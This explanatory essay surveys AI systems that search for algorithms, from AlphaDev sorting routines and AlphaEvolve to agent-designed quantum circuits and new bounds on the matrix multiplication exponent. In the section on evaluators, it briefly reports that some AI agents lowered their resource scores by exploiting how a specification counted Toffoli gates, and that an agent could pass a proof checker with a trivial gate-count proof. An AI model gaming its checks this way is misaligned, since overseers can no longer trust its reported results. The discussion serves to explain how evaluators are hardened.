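The gain shrinks on long lists because most of the work in sorting them is dividing them up. Sorting time still grows with length in the same way, and a lower bound on the number of comparisons limits how much anyone could improve that growth.

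Most of the 70% probably came from replacing branching code, which a person could have done, rather than from the missing instruction. A branch is a point where the processor must predict which instructions come next, and it loses time if the prediction is wrong. The new library code avoids branches, but human-designed sorting networks already did that. When Mankowitz and colleagues compared AlphaDev's routines for lists of up to three, four or five numbers with benchmarks built from such networks, the running time fell by only 4 to 6%.

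A weak baseline can also exaggerate the gain on long lists. In *Improving Merge Sort and Quick Sort Performance by Utilizing Alphadev's Sorting Networks*, Aly, Jensen and ElAarag (2025) added routines that sort six to eight numbers to quicksort and measured a 1.5-fold speed-up on lists of 25,000 to a million items. The lists were already sorted, and the baseline was classical quicksort rather than a tuned library.

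### Shorter and faster programs

Mankowitz and colleagues also claimed to have proved by brute force that no program shorter than 17 instructions can sort three numbers. The search covered about 10³² programs and took more than three days, even with shortcuts. Within weeks, *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev* (Neri, 2023) presented a 14-instruction program that does it by looping back to reuse its own code. Because AlphaDev's programs have no loops or branches, Neri added a 15-instruction program without any. It makes three comparisons, then uses a small table to look up where each number belongs.

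Both of Neri's programs use instructions outside the limited set that AlphaDev searched. Ullrich and Hack's results support the original claim within that set, since their minimum of 11 instructions becomes 17 when the three loads and three stores are added. The error was to present that minimum as a lower bound for every program the processor can run.

Neri's third program challenges the paper's title more directly. Compilers turn its ordinary C++ into 18 instructions, one more than AlphaDev's program has, but in his timings AlphaDev's took between 6 and 29% longer, depending on the processor and compiler. Neri thought somebody had very likely written his program before. AlphaDev had optimised this routine for length, which the DeepMind team had found to correlate closely with speed in programs without branches, but the shortest program was evidently not always the fastest. The team's own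 library patch sorted five numbers with a 43-instruction routine instead of the 42-instruction one, because the longer one made for more efficient C++.

Ullrich and Hack then searched without learning. Their programs contain no constants and can only compare the inputs with one another, so a program that sorts all six orderings of 1, 2 and 3 sorts any three numbers. The search tracks what each partial program has done to all six orderings. If two partial programs have had the same effect, it needs to keep only one. It also drops any program that has overwritten one of the numbers, because that number can't be recovered.

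This search ran about a hundred times faster on an ordinary notebook computer than AlphaDev did on specialised processors. For three numbers, it listed every shortest program, so Ullrich and Hack could time them all and keep the fastest. For four numbers, it proved that no program of 19 instructions works, not counting loads and stores. AlphaDev's program and the human benchmark, which both have 28 instructions with loads and stores included, are therefore the shortest possible with this instruction set. For longer programs, there are too many partial programs to hold in memory, so the search has to discard those that look unpromising and can no longer prove that the program it finds is the shortest.

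## How do language models search for algorithms, and what have they found?

Random changes usually break a program, but a language model can generate better ones. It is a neural network trained to continue text, including a lot of code. When a prompt contains a sorting routine and a request for a faster one, the output tends to be something a programmer might have tried. Many of these changes are still useless, so a search system runs each one and uses an evaluator to choose which to keep.

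### The loop

The best-known system of this kind is AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025. One of its test problems was to fit 26 circles of any size into a square with sides of length 1, without overlaps, so that the radii add up to as much as possible. A person supplies the evaluator and a starting program, which can be very poor. The system then repeats these steps:

1. It keeps an archive of programs with their scores.
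2. It picks one program as the parent, usually a high scorer, and a few others as inspiration.
3. It writes a prompt containing the problem, the chosen programs and their scores.
4. A language model replies with an edit to the parent, listing the lines to remove and the lines to put in their place.
5. The system makes the edit and runs the new program, stopping it if it takes too long.
6. The evaluator checks that every circle is inside the square and that none of the 325 pairs overlaps, then adds up the radii.
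7. The new program goes into the archive with its score, where it can become a parent in turn.

The language model doesn't change during the search, so anything the system learns has to be stored in the archive. If the system always chose the best program as the parent, the archive would soon fill with minor variants of it. FunSearch, AlphaEvolve's predecessor at DeepMind, therefore kept several separate populations, called islands. Every few hours it emptied the worse half of the islands and restarted each with a program from the better half.

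### From cap sets to bin packing

FunSearch produced its first new mathematics in 2023, on the cap set problem. The problem concerns the 6,561 points that have eight coordinates, each 0, 1 or 2. A cap set is a collection of these points with no three in a line, where a line that runs off one side comes back on the other. Before FunSearch, the largest known cap set had 496 points.

DeepMind's researchers wrote a short program that takes the points in order of priority and adds each one unless it would complete a line. The language model wrote only the function that sets the priorities. Every working candidate therefore produced a valid cap set, and its score was the number of points in the set. FunSearch found a set of 512 points. This result is easy to check. Any two points lie on a line with exactly one other point, so a computer only has to go through the 130,816 pairs in the set and confirm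 that the third point is always missing.

Only 4 of 140 FunSearch runs found the set of 512. One success is enough for the mathematics, but a researcher who ran FunSearch ten times would have about a three-in-four chance of missing it, so comparisons between search systems based on a few runs are unreliable. The runs are also large. *The Little Scientist* (Smith, 2026) cites two million programs and $800 to $1,400 of computing for one instance of a related problem.

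A cap set is a single object, whereas an algorithm has to solve every instance of a problem. FunSearch came closer to finding such an algorithm in its work on bin packing, where items arrive one at a time and a rule has to put each into a bin without information about what comes next. A common rule, best fit, puts each item in the fullest bin with enough room. If an item of size 40 arrives when one bin has 45 units left and another has 70, best fit uses the first and leaves a gap of 5, which may never be filled. FunSearch's rule uses the fullest bin only when the fit is very tight, and otherwise usually puts the item where the remaining space will be more useful.

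On one family of test problems with 5,000 items each, best fit exceeded the theoretical minimum number of bins by about 4%, and FunSearch's rule exceeded it by 0.7%. With 100,000 items, the figures were 3.8% and 0.03%. The test items were new, but FunSearch had developed its rule on items with the same mix of sizes. Best fit is a simple, general rule that makes no assumptions about size, so beating it is weaker evidence of surpassing human design than beating a specialist's method for that mix would be.

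### AlphaEvolve's record

FunSearch evolved one short function at a time, whereas AlphaEvolve can edit whole programs. DeepMind tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics, and it matched the best known result on about 75% of them and improved on it in about 20%. Its most publicised result was a scheme for multiplying 4 × 4 matrices. A more typical result was an arrangement in 11 dimensions of 593 spheres that all touch a central sphere of the same size, one more than the previous record.

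Most of these results are single constructions, like the cap set. The 20% success rate applies to problems that people chose partly because a computer could score the answers, and specialists had worked hard on some of them and much less on others. The rate therefore doesn't estimate how often AlphaEvolve would beat experts at designing algorithms in general.

Google also uses AlphaEvolve on its own systems. Its data centres have to assign computing jobs to machines, which is a form of bin packing with both processor time and memory to fill. According to DeepMind, a short rule that AlphaEvolve found keeps an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources from going to waste. AlphaEvolve also sped up a matrix routine used to train Gemini, Google's language model, by 23%, which cut total training time by 1%. These programs had to beat code that Google was already using, which is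 a stronger baseline than a textbook rule. But Google made the measurements, and outsiders can't repeat them.

### A contest with people

Programming contests provide a more open comparison. AtCoder, a Japanese company, sets optimisation problems for which nobody is expected to find the best answer, and ranks entrants' programs by their scores on inputs the entrants haven't seen. In AtCoder Heuristic Contest 058, in December 2025, entrants had four hours to write a program that decided when to buy and upgrade machines to maximise production. ALE-Agent, a system from the Tokyo company Sakana AI, finished first in a field of more than 800 people. Sakana AI put the cost at about $1,300.

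ALE-Agent keeps several candidate programs and asks language models to improve the promising ones. Sakana AI's researchers had put advice about standard optimisation techniques into its prompts, but they could not have tailored that advice to a problem nobody had seen. Everyone had the same problem and deadline, so the result does not depend on an old or badly tuned baseline. The deadline helped ALE-Agent, because software can write and test a huge number of programs in four hours. In July 2025, the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak had narrowly beaten an OpenAI system in AtCoder's ten-hour final, but neither contest shows what a specialist could do with a month.

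### Algorithms for computers that do not exist yet

Language models have also redesigned quantum circuits that no existing computer can run. A quantum circuit is an algorithm written as a sequence of operations, called gates, on qubits, the quantum counterparts of bits. The circuits scientists most want to use need larger, more reliable quantum computers than any built so far. Ordinary computers can't simulate most of them either, because describing the state of 100 qubits can take 2¹⁰⁰ numbers.

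Some quantum circuits are easier to test because they consist almost entirely of reversible logic, meaning ordinary logical steps that can also run backwards. If the input is a definite string of zeros and ones, the qubits keep definite values throughout, so an ordinary computer can simulate the circuit. In October 2026, researchers from Anthropic, Harvard and the quantum-computing company QuEra released a preprint on eight tasks of this kind. According to The Vanguard USA's *Claude designs leaner quantum circuits in Anthropic study*, they gave Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 a plain-language description of each task. The model wrote circuits as Python programs, and an evaluator tested them and scored them by multiplying the number of qubits by the number of gates, with lower scores being better. In seven of the tasks, Claude found circuits that used fewer qubits and fewer Toffoli gates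 than the best published designs. A Toffoli gate flips one bit if two others are both 1, and it takes a lot of resources to run on an error-corrected quantum computer.

The eighth task was modular inversion, a step in quantum attacks on a common kind of encryption. The inverse of 3 modulo 7, for example, is 5, because 3 × 5 = 15 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 7. A fast classical method called divsteps finds inverses through a long series of yes-or-no choices. An ordinary program can discard each choice after using it, but a reversible circuit must be able to undo every step, so earlier approaches stored the choices in extra qubits. In a 53-hour run, Claude found a formula that recovers the choices from the numbers being calculated. Compared with the earlier design with the fewest qubits, one of the resulting circuits uses 12% more qubits and 17 times fewer gates. Eurasia Review's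 *AI Is Rewriting The Quantum Race Before The Hardware Is Ready* points out that other earlier designs already used fewer gates than the new circuit, but needed many more qubits.

Claude checked the formula with simulations and wrote it up in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The evidence for the circuits in general comes from tests on sampled inputs. One circuit, part of a proposed quantum method for optimisation, is designed to fail occasionally. It sets aside 19 temporary qubits, although the worst case would need 665, and about one input in 10,000 needs more than 19. That rate comes from 403 million simulations, according to the Russian news report *Claude Mythos 5 самостоятельно разработал квантовые схемы* (2026). The failure rate is acceptable for this application, but it means that the old and new circuits meet different specifications.

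The researchers wrote the task descriptions and made Claude develop several approaches in parallel, because in early experiments it had tended to use well-known methods. During the inversion run, they also occasionally prompted it to think more broadly. These records may soon be broken, as *Leveraging verifiable structure in quantum circuits to find more efficient compilations* (2026), by an independent group, reports unpublished improvements on every published circuit for three such tasks, including decoding for the same optimisation method.

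### Replacing tests with proofs

When an ordinary computer cannot simulate a circuit, the evaluator has to be a proof checker. *Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI* (Shirobokov, Jaderberg and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system at Google DeepMind. A researcher writes a specification in Lean with blanks for the circuit, the resources it uses and the proofs that both are correct. Teams of agents, which are copies of the Gemini 4 language model that can run programs and edit files, try to fill in the blanks. A separate verifier checks each submission against the original specification, so a team cannot pass by making the problem easier.

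Several teams work on each problem. They share verified circuits and notes on failed approaches through a wiki, and every four hours they hold a written conference to criticise one another's proposals. The measure of a circuit's resource use is its number of qubits multiplied by its number of T gates, a type of gate that needs especially large resources on error-corrected machines.

| Task | Best earlier cost | New cost | Reduction |
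|---|---|---|---|
| Arcsine of a 25-bit number | about 1.08 × 10⁸ | 3.70 × 10⁵ | 290-fold |
| How fast fusion fuel slows a particle | 5.42 × 10¹⁵ | 4.59 × 10¹⁴ | 11.8-fold |
| Motion in a light-sensitive molecule | 4.98 × 10¹⁵ | 6.06 × 10¹⁴ | 8.2-fold |
| Energy levels of a drug-metabolising enzyme | 1.09 × 10¹² | 4.37 × 10¹¹ | 2.5-fold |

The arcsine (the angle with a given sine) is the exception because testable circuits exist for it. The agents started with those circuits and, using tests alone, reached a cost of 498,168, about 217 times below the baseline. Working with proofs reduced the cost by another quarter, partly through gates that ordinary tests cannot handle. Most of the 290-fold gain therefore came from the older, test-based search. The baseline is a 2018 design that calculates a square root by repeated approximation. Shirobokov and colleagues acknowledge that a more recent square-root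 circuit could lower the baseline's cost by up to a factor of three, which would reduce the gain to roughly 100-fold.

The fusion result depended on proof. The circuit simulates 218 electrons in many small steps, and the number of steps depends on the strongest interaction that the qubits could represent. The baseline has to allow for impossible cases, such as a crowd of electrons in the same place. The agents' circuit switches to a grid of positions, where a law of physics rules out such crowds by allowing at most two electrons at any point. It needs 12.8 times fewer steps, although each step takes 1.42 times as many T gates. It also uses 4,338 qubits instead of 5,650, and together these changes account for the nearly 12-fold saving.

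For the enzyme, Shirobokov and colleagues first roughly halved the published estimate of the computation needed by adding other people's later improvements, which makes their 2.5-fold gain more believable. The main idea was a different way of storing which part of the calculation comes next. Earlier researchers had tried it, found it slightly worse than the usual method and suggested combining the two. The agents combined them and proved that the combination worked.

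The fifth problem was searching a list. Grover's quantum algorithm finds a marked item among N in roughly √N look-ups, and it is proven that no quantum algorithm can improve on that rate of growth. The agents worked on the constant factor when many look-ups happen at once. Their circuits find all the marked items in up to 2.57 times fewer rounds than the best published methods, and any one of them in up to 1.22 times fewer. Some of the gain comes from combining published methods, but the largest gains come from a new method that searches over whole sets of candidates at once instead of dividing the list into blocks.

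Lean has checked that each circuit does what its specification requires and uses no more resources than claimed. The resource figures for the older circuits are estimates from published papers, and nobody has proved that those circuits were the best available. Multiplying qubits by T gates only approximates the resources a real machine would need. The scientific simulations are still far too large for the first error-corrected quantum computers. People chose the problems, wrote the specifications and set up the teams, but did not suggest methods or steer the agents during the search.

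### What earns the credit?

These systems may work for reasons other than their archives, islands and conferences. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compares two much simpler methods with ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve. Independent sampling generates many programs with a language model and keeps the best. Batch sampling generates a batch of programs, shows the model some of those that ran, chosen at random regardless of score, and then generates another batch.

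Each method had a budget of $20 per problem on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems. Batch sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six, and independent sampling did so on four. Against AlphaEvolve's published results, the numbers were four and two. These five problems show the range:

| Problem | Better if | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Independent | Batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packing 26 circles | higher | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |
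| Uncertainty inequality | lower | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| First autocorrelation inequality | lower | 1.505 | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 |
| Sums and differences of sets | higher | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
| Touching spheres in 11 dimensions | higher | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |

How people set up the problem often mattered more than which system they used. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for circle packing includes the best known total and hints such as placing larger circles near the centre. ShinkaEvolve reached its published record in all three runs with this prompt, but in only one of three with a plain prompt. AlphaEvolve had improved the best known value for the uncertainty inequality from 0.3523 to 0.3521. After Gideoni and colleagues rewrote the problem to allow a larger class of functions, ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods reached 0.3482. Their reformulation contributed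 more to that result than any of the search systems did.

Smith's experiment took apart an agent he had built that followed the scientific method. Before each change to its program, the agent wrote down a hypothesis and a prediction, then compared them with the result afterwards. The task was to find the short DNA patterns that particular proteins bind to. The agent's best algorithm scored 0.842 on average for 132 proteins, against 0.803 for STREME, a standard tool, and ran 11 times as fast.

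He then registered a plan in advance and tested ten versions of the system, most with parts removed, in ten runs each. The baseline was the expected best score from 15 independent attempts by the same model, about 0.846 on a set of synthetic test cases. The full system scored 0.794 after 15 attempts and used seven to eight times as much text. Seven of the ten versions failed to beat independent attempts that used the prompt from the version without a scientific procedure. The simplest version scored highest, at 0.890, and its prompt contained only the problem, the scoring interface, the baseline and the previous attempt. That advantage disappeared on real genomic data, where the best programs from the full system, the simplest version and the independent attempts scored between 0.874 and 0.877.

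Smith concludes that language-model agents sample and remix what they learned in training and do not reason beyond it. That claim is too broad for an experiment with one model and one problem. But his results do show that asking a model to behave like a scientist can waste money, and that designers need to compare a search loop with independent sampling before they credit the loop for what it finds.

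AlphaEvolve did much better than the simple methods on the harder problems of touching spheres and sums and differences of sets. When DeepMind's researchers removed parts of AlphaEvolve, including the evolution itself, the results on matrix multiplication and touching spheres got worse. But Gideoni and colleagues note that AlphaEvolve's published runs probably had a much larger budget and more expert knowledge in the prompts, so its lead over the simple methods doesn't show what evolution contributed. They ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem, though, and a single run can be very misleading, since FunSearch succeeded in only 4 of 140 runs.

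Keeping earlier work seems most useful when an improvement takes many steps. In the molecule problem, the record passed from one of DeepMind's teams to another eight times, and the final circuit combined ideas from three teams. Across the three scientific problems, Shirobokov and colleagues attribute 61% of the savings to ideas from within a team, 24% to the conferences and 15% to the wiki. They did not give a single team the same total computing budget, so nobody knows whether it would have found the same ideas alone.

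### Why the evaluator matters

All these systems rely on testing a great many ideas, most of them bad. Suppose one idea in a million is a real improvement. If each test takes a thousandth of a second, a computer can test a million ideas in 17 minutes. If each test is an hour-long experiment, the same search takes 114 years. Accuracy matters as much as speed. If the test wrongly passes one bad idea in a thousand, about a thousand bad ideas would pass along with the good one, and some might well score higher than it.

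Cap sets, circle packings and Lean proofs avoid both problems because a computer can check them quickly and exactly. Smith's synthetic test cases were quick to run but inexact. In one run, the best program's score on real genomic data rose from 0.816 to 0.844, then fell to 0.699 as the search adapted to the synthetic cases. Gideoni and colleagues found a similar problem when search systems designed procedures that call a language model several times to solve competition mathematics problems. The answers varied from one attempt to the next, so the searches kept procedures that had merely been lucky. On new questions, all of them did worse than a human-designed procedure that asks the model several times and takes the most common answer.

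An exact proof checker can still check the wrong statement. Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Lean-QuantumAlg*, give the example of a circuit that swaps two qubits using three gates. An agent could prove that the circuit works and then "prove" its gate count by showing that 3 = 1 + 1 + 1, which is true whatever the circuit contains. It could also hide a calculation that needs many gates by declaring it a single gate. The paper's framework calculates resource use from the same run that the correctness proof describes, but a person still has to check that the problem is the intended one and that the basic gates are realistic. Some of DeepMind's agents lowered their resource totals by exploiting the way a specification counted Toffoli gates, and the researchers had to rewrite the specification.

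In *Automating quantum circuit optimization with AI agents*, Crichigno and Flammia (2026) have an agent help build the evaluator too. The agent defines the exact problem with a researcher, then tests the evaluator on a solved case, published results and deliberately broken solutions before the search begins. They limit the method to problems whose solutions a computer can verify exactly and efficiently. Barstow's oil-well programs would not qualify, because a borehole expert had to say what the right answer was.

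## Do machine-found records stand up? The case of matrix multiplication

Specialists have looked for faster ways to multiply matrices since 1969, so a new record here has to beat stronger competition than most records in the last section. Matrix multiplication also takes up much of the computing in scientific simulations and language models.

### Seven products instead of eight

Take two 2 × 2 matrices, the first with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the second with rows (e, f) and (g, h). Their product has rows (ae + bg, af + bh) and (ce + dg, cf + dh), which takes eight multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven:

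- P1 = (a + d)(e + h)
- P2 = (c + d)e
- P3 = a(f − h)
- P4 = d(g − e)
- P5 = (a + b)h
- P6 = (c − a)(e + f)
- P7 = (b − d)(g + h)

The top row of the answer is P1 + P4 − P5 + P7 and P3 + P5, and the bottom row is P2 + P4 and P1 − P2 + P3 + P6. We can check the top right entry by expanding P3 + P5 into af − ah + ah + bh. The two middle terms cancel and leave af + bh.

This is inefficient for single numbers, because it takes 18 additions and subtractions instead of four. But the letters from the first matrix stay on the left of each product, so the method also works when the letters stand for matrices, for which xy and yx usually differ. A 4 × 4 matrix is a 2 × 2 grid of 2 × 2 blocks. Strassen's method multiplies two such grids with seven block products, each of which takes seven multiplications of numbers, so the total is 49 instead of 64.

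Each further doubling of the matrix size multiplies the number of products by seven instead of eight. Multiplying two matrices with n = 2^k rows therefore takes 7^k products, or n^(log₂ 7), which is about n^2.807. For matrices with 1,024 rows, the school method takes 1,073,741,824 products and Strassen's takes 282,475,249, according to Xataka's *Hemos pasado 57 años buscando el 'santo grial' de las multiplicaciones*.

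### A puzzle in three dimensions

Finding such a scheme means solving a puzzle with a cube of numbers, which mathematicians call a tensor. The cube's three directions stand for the first matrix, the second matrix and the answer. For 2 × 2 matrices, each direction has four layers, one for each entry of its matrix. A cell contains 1 if the product of its two input entries is one of the terms summed to give its output entry, and 0 otherwise. Eight of the 64 cells contain a 1.

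Each product in a scheme adds a block to the cube. P1 multiplies a + d by e + h and is added to the top left and bottom right entries of the answer, so it puts a 1 in 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 cells. Only two of those belong there (ae in the top left and dh in the bottom right), and the other products have to cancel the remaining six. A scheme is a list of blocks that add up to the right cube, and the smallest number of blocks that can do this is the tensor's rank. Anyone can check a proposed scheme by adding up its blocks.

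### AlphaTensor and the flip graph

DeepMind turned this puzzle into a game for AlphaTensor, its 2022 system. The game starts with the full cube, each move subtracts one block, and the player wins by reaching all zeros. AlphaTensor lost a point for every move, and lost more if it ran out of moves before reaching all zeros, so a higher score meant a shorter scheme. It learned partly from puzzles that its designers made by adding random blocks together, so that they knew the solutions in advance.

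For 4 × 4 matrices in arithmetic modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0, there are about 280 trillion possible moves at each turn. AlphaTensor found a scheme with 47 products, two fewer than Strassen's. It works only modulo 2, because some of the unwanted terms add up to even numbers, which count as zero there. For ordinary numbers, the 4 × 4 record stayed at 49 products.

AlphaTensor had also reduced the count for 5 × 5 matrices modulo 2 from 98 to 96. Within days, Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer, two mathematicians in Austria, started from its scheme and got down to 95 without a neural network. Their method, which they later developed into flip-graph search, looks for two products that share a factor. Suppose a scheme adds uv to one set of output entries and uw to another. It can compute u(v + w) instead of uv, as long as it also subtracts uw from the first set. This flip changes neither the answer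 nor the number of products, but after many random flips, two products sometimes become alike enough to merge into one. The search later improved the 5 × 5 count for ordinary numbers too, from 98 to 97.

AlphaTensor's record for 4 × 4 matrices survived, but its 5 × 5 record lasted less than two weeks before a random walk beat it. The walk started from AlphaTensor's scheme, though, so the result doesn't show that the walk would have succeeded without it.

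### Forty-eight products

In May 2025, DeepMind announced that AlphaEvolve had found a scheme for multiplying 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 products. AlphaEvolve rewrote a program that gradually adjusts the numbers in a set of blocks until they add up to the right cube, and the improved program found the scheme. Used recursively, the scheme gives an exponent of log₄ 48, or about 2.792. DeepMind described the scheme as the first improvement on Strassen's method in this setting in 56 years.

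The words "in this setting" matter, because a method with 48 products was already known in 1968. Shmuel Winograd had noticed that

x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ = (x₁ + y₂)(x₂ + y₁) − x₁x₂ − y₁y₂.

The right side has three multiplications and the left only two, but x₁x₂ depends only on a row of the first matrix and y₁y₂ only on a column of the second, so each can be computed once and reused across a whole row or column of the answer. For 4 × 4 matrices, the 16 entries take two products each, which makes 32, and the rows add eight more and the columns another eight, for a total of 48. In 1970 Abraham Waksman reduced this to 46 with a method that divides by two, and in 2019 Andreas Rosowski reached 46 without the division.

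AlphaEvolve did not set a record for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices of ordinary numbers with the fewest multiplications. But expanding Winograd's formula gives y₂x₂ where the answer needs x₂y₂, and these products are equal for numbers but usually not for matrices. The formula therefore fails when the entries are themselves matrices, so it can't be used recursively, whereas AlphaEvolve's scheme can. DeepMind's claim was right, though it is easy to mistake for a claim about all methods, including those that work only on numbers.

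The scheme's other weakness was that it needed complex numbers even when the matrices contained only real ones. A month later, Jean-Guillaume Dumas, Clément Pernet and Alexandre Sedoglavic transformed it into an equivalent scheme that uses only fractions. Nobody seems to have published a scheme with 47 products for ordinary numbers.

### Does it make computers faster?

AlphaEvolve's scheme takes 48 products, one fewer than two rounds of Strassen's method. For matrices with 1,024 rows, five rounds of it take about 255 million products, roughly 10% fewer than Strassen's. This count leaves out additions and the time spent moving data in and out of memory, which is often longer than the time spent on arithmetic. Most libraries still use a carefully arranged form of the school method, and Strassen's is usually worthwhile only for matrices with thousands of rows.

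DeepMind did get speed-ups when it measured speed. In one experiment it rewarded AlphaTensor for schemes that ran fast on a particular chip, and reported gains of 10 to 20% on large matrices. The 23% speed-up in Gemini's training code came from dividing a large multiplication into better-sized pieces, not from the 48-product scheme. Peran, Hobor and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Optimizers*, argue that researchers should label claims like the 23% speed-up as coming from a closed system. The 48-product scheme doesn't need that label, because DeepMind published the blocks.

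### The exponent

Theorists care most about how fast the number of arithmetic operations grows with the size of the matrices. The matrix multiplication exponent, ω (omega), is the lowest power of n that methods for large n × n matrices can get arbitrarily close to. It cannot be less than 2, because the answer has n² entries to write down. Most specialists have long suspected that it is exactly 2.

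Every small scheme that works on blocks gives an upper bound on ω, but other methods give much better bounds. In 1978, Victor Pan's scheme for 70 × 70 matrices achieved an exponent of 2.795, and by 1982 he had reached 2.773, lower than AlphaEvolve's 2.792. Strassen introduced the laser method in 1986. It starts with a tensor that takes few multiplications to compute and contains several small matrix multiplications that share variables. It then combines a huge number of copies of the tensor and discards parts until the remaining matrix multiplications are independent. Don Coppersmith and Winograd used a refined version to reach 2.3755 in 1990, and all later progress up to 2024 came from choosing more carefully which parts to keep.

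Making those choices is an optimisation problem, and any valid solution proves a bound. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues, August 2026) proved a bound of 2.371177. Several of the researchers work at DeepMind, and others, including Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams, helped set the earlier records. Another, Renfei Zhou, told Quanta Magazine in 2024 that the point was "to see how close to 2 you can come" (*New breakthrough brings matrix multiplication closer to ideal*).

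The team first rewrote the problem so that standard machine-learning software could solve a bigger version of it, with 7 million adjustable numbers instead of about 25,000. This lowered the bound by 0.000097. AlphaEvolve then improved the optimiser, which brought the total reduction to 0.000162. AlphaEvolve therefore accounts for about 40% of a very small gain. In October, *A faster matrix multiplication algorithm through structured optimization* (2026) lowered the bound by another 0.000018.

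The same month, OpenAI released a proof by an unnamed internal model that ω is at most 9/4, or 2.25.

| Year | Who | Upper bound on ω |
|---|---|---|
| 1969 | Strassen | 2.8074 |
| 1986 | Strassen, laser method | 2.479 |
| 1990 | Coppersmith and Winograd | 2.3755 |
| 2024 | Alman and colleagues | 2.371339 |
| August 2026 | Dupont and colleagues | 2.371177 |
| October 2026 | *A faster matrix multiplication algorithm through structured optimization* | 2.371159 |
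| October 2026 | OpenAI's model | 2.25 |

The last step is nearly thirty times as large as all the progress between 1990 and 2024. Better optimisation of the usual kind could not have achieved it, because Andris Ambainis, Yuval Filmus and François Le Gall proved in 2015 that a broad generalisation of the laser method, applied to the tensor everyone was using, cannot give a bound below 2.3078.

### How the proof works

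The new element is polynomial multiplication, which takes little computation. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) turned OpenAI's argument into an explicit algorithm. A small case shows the algorithm's main trick.

Take a polynomial A = s + tz and four numbers p₁, p₂, p₃ and p₄. The aim is to find A times each number using only three multiplications by A:

1. Multiply A by p₁ − p₂z, by p₂ − p₃z and by p₃ − p₄z.
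2. Multiply the second result by z and the third by z², and add up all three. Everything in the middle cancels, which leaves Ap₁ − Ap₄z³.
3. Read off Ap₁ from the terms without z and with z. Then use the first result to find Ap₂, the second to find Ap₃ and the third to find Ap₄.

The proof uses the fact that the sum in step 2 has no z² term. Before multiplying, it adds εuz to the first input and εvz to the second, where u and v are two more numbers and ε is tiny. The z² term of the sum is now ε(sv + tu), and dividing by ε gives sv + tu, which has the same form as an entry of a matrix product. The other terms pick up errors proportional to ε, which a standard technique removes with little extra computation.

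Three multiplications have given five results. Nothing is saved yet, because each input has grown from one coefficient to two. With long polynomials, the growth matters much less. In general, c multiplications give c + 2 results, a gain of 2/c, while the inputs can get longer by as little as 3/c. Pass repeats the trick in many variables at once, which compounds both effects, and then lets the two inputs and the output exchange roles so that the saving applies to every dimension of the matrices. For any fixed c, he can get as close as he likes to the exponent

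(3/2) × log(1 + 3/(c − 1)) / log(1 + 2/c).

With c = 10 the exponent is about 2.367, below every bound from the laser method. With c = 100 it is about 2.261. As c grows, the ratio of the logarithms approaches 3/2, so the exponent approaches 9/4.

*Semidirect sums of tensors and the matrix multiplication exponent* (Li, 2026) explains a method, found by OpenAI's model and missed by earlier researchers, for merging small matrix multiplications into a larger one. Strassen's 1986 tensor contains small multiplications that share their outputs, but an index that counts rows in one can count columns in another. Coppersmith and Winograd called such indices "schizophrenic". The laser method works around this conflict by discarding much of the structure. Li shows that applying the new method once to Strassen's original tensor lowers Strassen's bound on the exponent from 2.479 to 2.322. Nobody had managed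 this in the forty years since the tensor was introduced.

This is a different kind of success from AlphaEvolve's. AlphaEvolve searched for better numbers within a framework that people had built, and an evaluator could score every attempt. A search for the new lemma would have had no such score to measure partial progress.

The result also has better support than most machine-made claims. In addition to Li and Pass's work, *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam, 2026) rewrote the proof in its own terms within weeks and extended it to every number system in which division works, including arithmetic modulo 2. These are preprints too, but a mistake is unlikely to have survived three separate reconstructions.

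None of this will speed up a real computer. Pass calls his algorithm "galactic", because the constant factors are enormous.

### Is 9/4 the end?

Amanov and colleagues proved that no combination of the ingredients in their proof can give a bound below 9/4, but this does not rule out other ideas. On 24 November, OpenAI released a 111-page manuscript, again by an unnamed model, claiming that ω is exactly 9/4.

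According to iXBT's *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026), the proof is by contradiction. If matrix multiplication had an exponent below 9/4, the circuits that check several lists for repeated items could be made smaller than a known lower bound allows. The conclusion is that multiplying two n × n matrices takes at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, even if additions are not counted.

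This claim needs more caution than the October one. It contradicts what most specialists expected, and when the manuscript appeared, nobody had announced an independent review. OpenAI supplied a Lean proof, but it covers only circuits without division, while the manuscript's theorem allows division. Even if the theorem is right, it has little bearing on small matrices. For the 4 × 4 case, the formula gives a lower bound of 12 products, which doesn't help decide whether 47 would be enough.

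### Beyond matrices

Matrix multiplication might be a lucky exception. In *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?* (14 August 2026), Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, looked more widely for changes of pace in public records. Reports of software vulnerabilities had risen sharply. OpenSSL, the encryption library, had 6 in all of 2025 and 39 by early August 2026. Mathematics had probably sped up as well, but none of seven records of algorithmic progress showed a clear acceleration.

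The chess program Stockfish has gained around 50 rating points a year since 2013 on fixed hardware. Only one change to its main code is credited to a language model, and that change made the program 0.6% faster. Gurobi, a commercial program for planning and scheduling problems, sped up by 13%, 8.6%, 13.1% and 0.6% in its last four annual releases, with none of the gains credited to AI. The record in a contest to compress a fixed sample of Wikipedia had stood since October 2023. AI had contributed to two of the series, both about training neural networks quickly, but its contributions were not unusually large.

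METR noted that in the seventh series, the matrix multiplication exponent, "every step is a human proof". Dupont and colleagues' paper appeared three days later, and OpenAI's proof followed in October. The finding is harder to dismiss in the other six series, although Cunningham and Rush had AI agents collect the data and warn that mistakes probably remain. They also point out that AI companies may be keeping their best algorithmic discoveries secret.

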